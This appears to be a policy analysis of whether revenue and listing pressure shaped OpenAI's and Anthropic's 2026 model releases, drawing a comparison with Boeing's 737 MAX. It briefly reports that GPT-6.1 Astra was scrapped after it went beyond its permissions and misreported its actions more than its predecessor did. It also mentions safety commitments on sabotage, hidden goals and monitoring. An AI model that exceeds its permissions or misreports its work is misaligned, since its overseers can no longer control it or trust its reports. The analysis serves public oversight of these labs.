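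The 2026 delays involved products that OpenAI planned to sell. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities, the top level in its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI expanded its tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also held back some large training runs for later versions of Astra and restarted one on 28 August.

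OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). If the model was ready on 7 August, the wait was 27 days. At OpenAI's run rate of $50 billion and the same 15% increase in sales used in the example, the wait would have cost the company about $550 million in revenue.

GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October in ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. It did worse than its predecessor in one evaluation of whether it stayed within its permissions and another of how it reported its actions (Kanchwala 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

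OpenAI had commercial reasons to go ahead with the launch, since it was losing money and competing closely with Anthropic. But Altman had said 16 days earlier that it was a bad time to go public, so no share sale depended on the launch. OpenAI had also started selling GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, so cancelling the next version cost it only the extra sales from an improvement.

OpenAI would probably have cancelled the model even without financial pressure, so the decision counts against the claim that it always puts revenue first. It is weaker evidence that the company would accept a large loss for safety, because an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did is also a bad product. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to slow down, because it competes with other labs for researchers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in August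 that more of its researchers would leave if it didn't pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* but argues that a private company should not make such decisions. The cost example supports this argument, because a lab can decide well when safety and profit favor the same choice, but outsiders still have no protection when the two conflict.

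GPT-6.2 Astra came out about seven weeks after the cancellation and soon after Anthropic's newest models. OpenAI may have needed those weeks to retrain and retest the model, or it may have hurried the release because of Anthropic's launch. The best check is to look at GPT-6.2's scores on the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 failed, and at whether OpenAI required the same scores in November as in September. A lower pass mark in November would be good evidence that pressure affected the release date. OpenAI wrote that month that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases, which is consistent with the cancellation but doesn't show whether pressure affected GPT-6.2's release date.

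### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because a model that finds security flaws can also exploit them. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), does not seem to have required the restriction. It sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that might sabotage their developers, and for automated research. It has no threshold for hacking, and the change log does not show that one has been removed since the rewrite in February.

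Outside evidence partly supports the lab's reason for its release decision. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit security flaws, which put it about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

If a general release of Mythos had raised Anthropic's sales by 15%, two months of restriction would have cost nearly $1.2 billion in revenue, based on average monthly sales in the second quarter. The true cost was probably lower, because Anthropic had too few chips in 2026 and might not have been able to serve a large new model to everyone. The restriction was also useful publicity for a company preparing to sell shares, because people learned that Anthropic had a model too powerful to sell freely.

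Anthropic released Fable 5 eight days after announcing its confidential draft prospectus, but that timing is weak evidence of a financial motive. Investors could not buy shares until November, so a launch in July or August would still have given them months of sales to examine. A better test is whether the new safeguards worked when Fable 5 came out. If Anthropic finished them in early June, that would explain the release date without a financial motive.

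Dario Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that, through such choices, Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points. Mythos is a plausible example, but an outsider would need Anthropic's own estimate, made at the time, of the sales it lost to know how much it gave up.

### Anthropic's November models

Anthropic had its strongest financial reason to hurry a release in November, when it had to persuade investors who wanted a lower share price. It then released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 about ten days before trading began.

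Anthropic's usual release pace is evidence that the listing did not affect the timing. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, and Anthropic had released two newer versions by about 9 November, an average of one every 11 weeks. At that pace, a new model would have been expected around then even without the listing.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's threshold for automated research, "though this assessment is uncertain". Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety framework, make the final decision on risk assessments and the release plans that depend on them. As chief executive, Amodei therefore helps decide on launches that can change the value of his own shares. This is a conflict of interest, but it is not evidence that he overruled anyone.

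The regular release schedule makes a rushed launch less likely, but the listing could still have moved the date by a week or two. To detect such a shift, an investigator would need the planned launch date from September and a record of any tests that Anthropic shortened or postponed until after the release.

### What investigators knew about Boeing

Boeing's 737 MAX is a well-documented case of schedule pressure. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In September 2020 the transport committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that financial pressure to compete with Airbus had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule.

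The committee could connect the pressure to particular choices. Boeing had agreed to give Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training, so managers had a reason to resist any change that would require the training. In a 2012 simulator session, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a fault in the flight control software and judged the result catastrophic. In 2018 a senior factory manager, Ed Pierson, warned his superiors that production pressure was creating safety risks and asked them to stop the line.

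| Evidence about Boeing | Equivalent at an AI lab | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| A customer contract with a penalty for extra training | Contracts or bonuses that depend on a launch date | Very little |
| Emails warning managers about the schedule | Messages between testers and managers | Leaks and some resignation letters |
| A 2016 survey in which 39% of the staff who checked safety for the regulator reported undue pressure | A survey of a lab's testers | None known |
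| Dated test results that managers had seen | Test results, with pass marks set in advance | Some results, but seldom the history of the pass marks |

The committee obtained hundreds of thousands of pages of records and interviewed Boeing staff, but only after the crashes. Boeing needed a regulator's approval before airlines could fly the aircraft, so investigators could compare what Boeing knew with what it had told the regulator. In August 2026 the US government's review of new AI models was still voluntary, and Axios reported that officials had not published its details.

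Outsiders can document the labs' motive and often the dates, but rarely a decision in which the motive changed the date. The *Financial Times* report on OpenAI comes closest, because people involved in the testing described the lost time and its cause. But it lacks documents like those that made the case against Boeing so strong. Evaluators working inside the labs could collect some of this evidence before an accident if they were allowed to see launch plans as well as models.

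### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

On 2 November, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. Zinner found that within eight days, the company had reported meeting the threshold in the second amendment to its prospectus. It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

A lab can reach this threshold in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 is not close to that. The second is for AI progress to be twice as fast as both what it would be without significant help from AI and the best sustained rate Anthropic has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the increase, and progress must look likely to speed up further.

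Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, larger computers and better methods together make training nine times as effective each year. At double that rate, training would become 81 times (9 × 9) as effective each year.

Anthropic had been close to the threshold for months. Its August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of that report, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. The November decision relies on forecasts, and METR says Anthropic's redactions prevented it from describing forecasts for future models, so outsiders can't check the decision.

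Meeting the threshold does not automatically pause anything. Anthropic plans to take these steps:

- record all its critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models
- pursue ambitious security research and test its models systematically for hidden goals
- get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
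- publish reports on all of this, with at least one independent reviewer.

If the public version of a risk report on a model past the threshold omits important information, Anthropic must give outside reviewers a nearly complete version. It will ask them to publish their comments within 30 days. Some of these duties depend on a particular model crossing the threshold, and Anthropic based its decision partly on models it had not yet built. It said it was still evaluating the implications.

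The disclosure is ambiguous as evidence about financial pressure. A company that feared investors' reaction might have waited until after the listing to announce that it had met a danger threshold. But in the same sentence Anthropic told investors that its research is speeding up, which appeals to those seeking growth. Its lawyers also had a strong reason to include the disclosure, because shareholders can sue over important omissions.

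### Promises that depend on rivals

In its first safety framework, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with plans it expects to carry out regardless of what others do, and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

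Its reason is that if a careful lab stops, careless ones may end up setting the pace of development. It still promises to delay in some situations. In the table, a "highly capable" model is one that has crossed the threshold for automated research.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no rival will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
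| All rivals that have or will soon have such models can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay as needed to do so |
| One rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Any other situation | Strongly consider pausing |

The last row covers the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor has weak protections. In mid-November the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, so Anthropic would struggle to show a clear lead. The second promise would apply only if Anthropic also had strong evidence about every rival's safety measures. Both promises to delay could easily lapse when competitive pressure was greatest.

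OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025 that allowed it to adjust its own requirements if another lab released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other lab's. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

These clauses have a reasonable purpose, since an absolute promise protects nobody if a lab breaks it under pressure. But if each lab can relax its standards because another has done so, standards could fall step by step without anyone breaking a rule. Anthropic has one safeguard against this. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. If Anthropic also published a list of each time it used that argument,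 outsiders could see whether the exception was becoming routine.

### Proposals to slow down together

Labs have called more and more urgently for a common slowdown. In June 2026, Anthropic wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for one in case models began building their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). By August, the frontier companies had signed a letter on "pacing" the frontier. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for labs to improve their models more slowly and warned that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom.

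Amodei's proposal had three parts: evaluators inside the labs, cooperation between democratic governments and industry on the pace of AI, and coordination with China. Anthropic committed only to the first part. Amodei still rejects a full pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

In the cost example, if the lab and its rival both waited a month, neither would take the other's customers, and the delay would cost the lab $600 million instead of $800 million. The lab would still lose money, because most of the harm falls on outsiders and removing the risk entirely would save the lab only $400 million on average. Private agreements between competitors to delay products could also break competition law. Legislation could solve both problems, and Amodei calls for it in his second essay.

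Amodei wants a law to include a "speed limit", a waiting period before a lab can use a new frontier model to improve its successors. Parekh reports that Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself as an experiment. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

The training delay may be the more expensive step. If it makes the next model six weeks late, Anthropic would lose about $1.1 billion in profit, based on the example's figures. The loss would be smaller if Anthropic used the chips to serve customers in the meantime or made up the time later. The delay goes further than the prospectus, in which Mowshowitz found that pacing had to apply to the whole industry.

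Critics think the steps are far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the level of ability that worries him. In that case, six 14-day waits would add 12 weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.

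Investors did not seem to mind the training delay. Anthropic's shares closed about 16% higher on 30 November, the day Amodei published the essay and revealed the delay. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that shareholders automatically punish a lab for slowing down. They may have thought six weeks was too short to matter, or expected a legal speed limit to protect the leading lab from its rivals. A delay long enough to satisfy the critics would test investors' tolerance much more, because Anthropic would still owe its suppliers about $70 billion in the year to September 2027.
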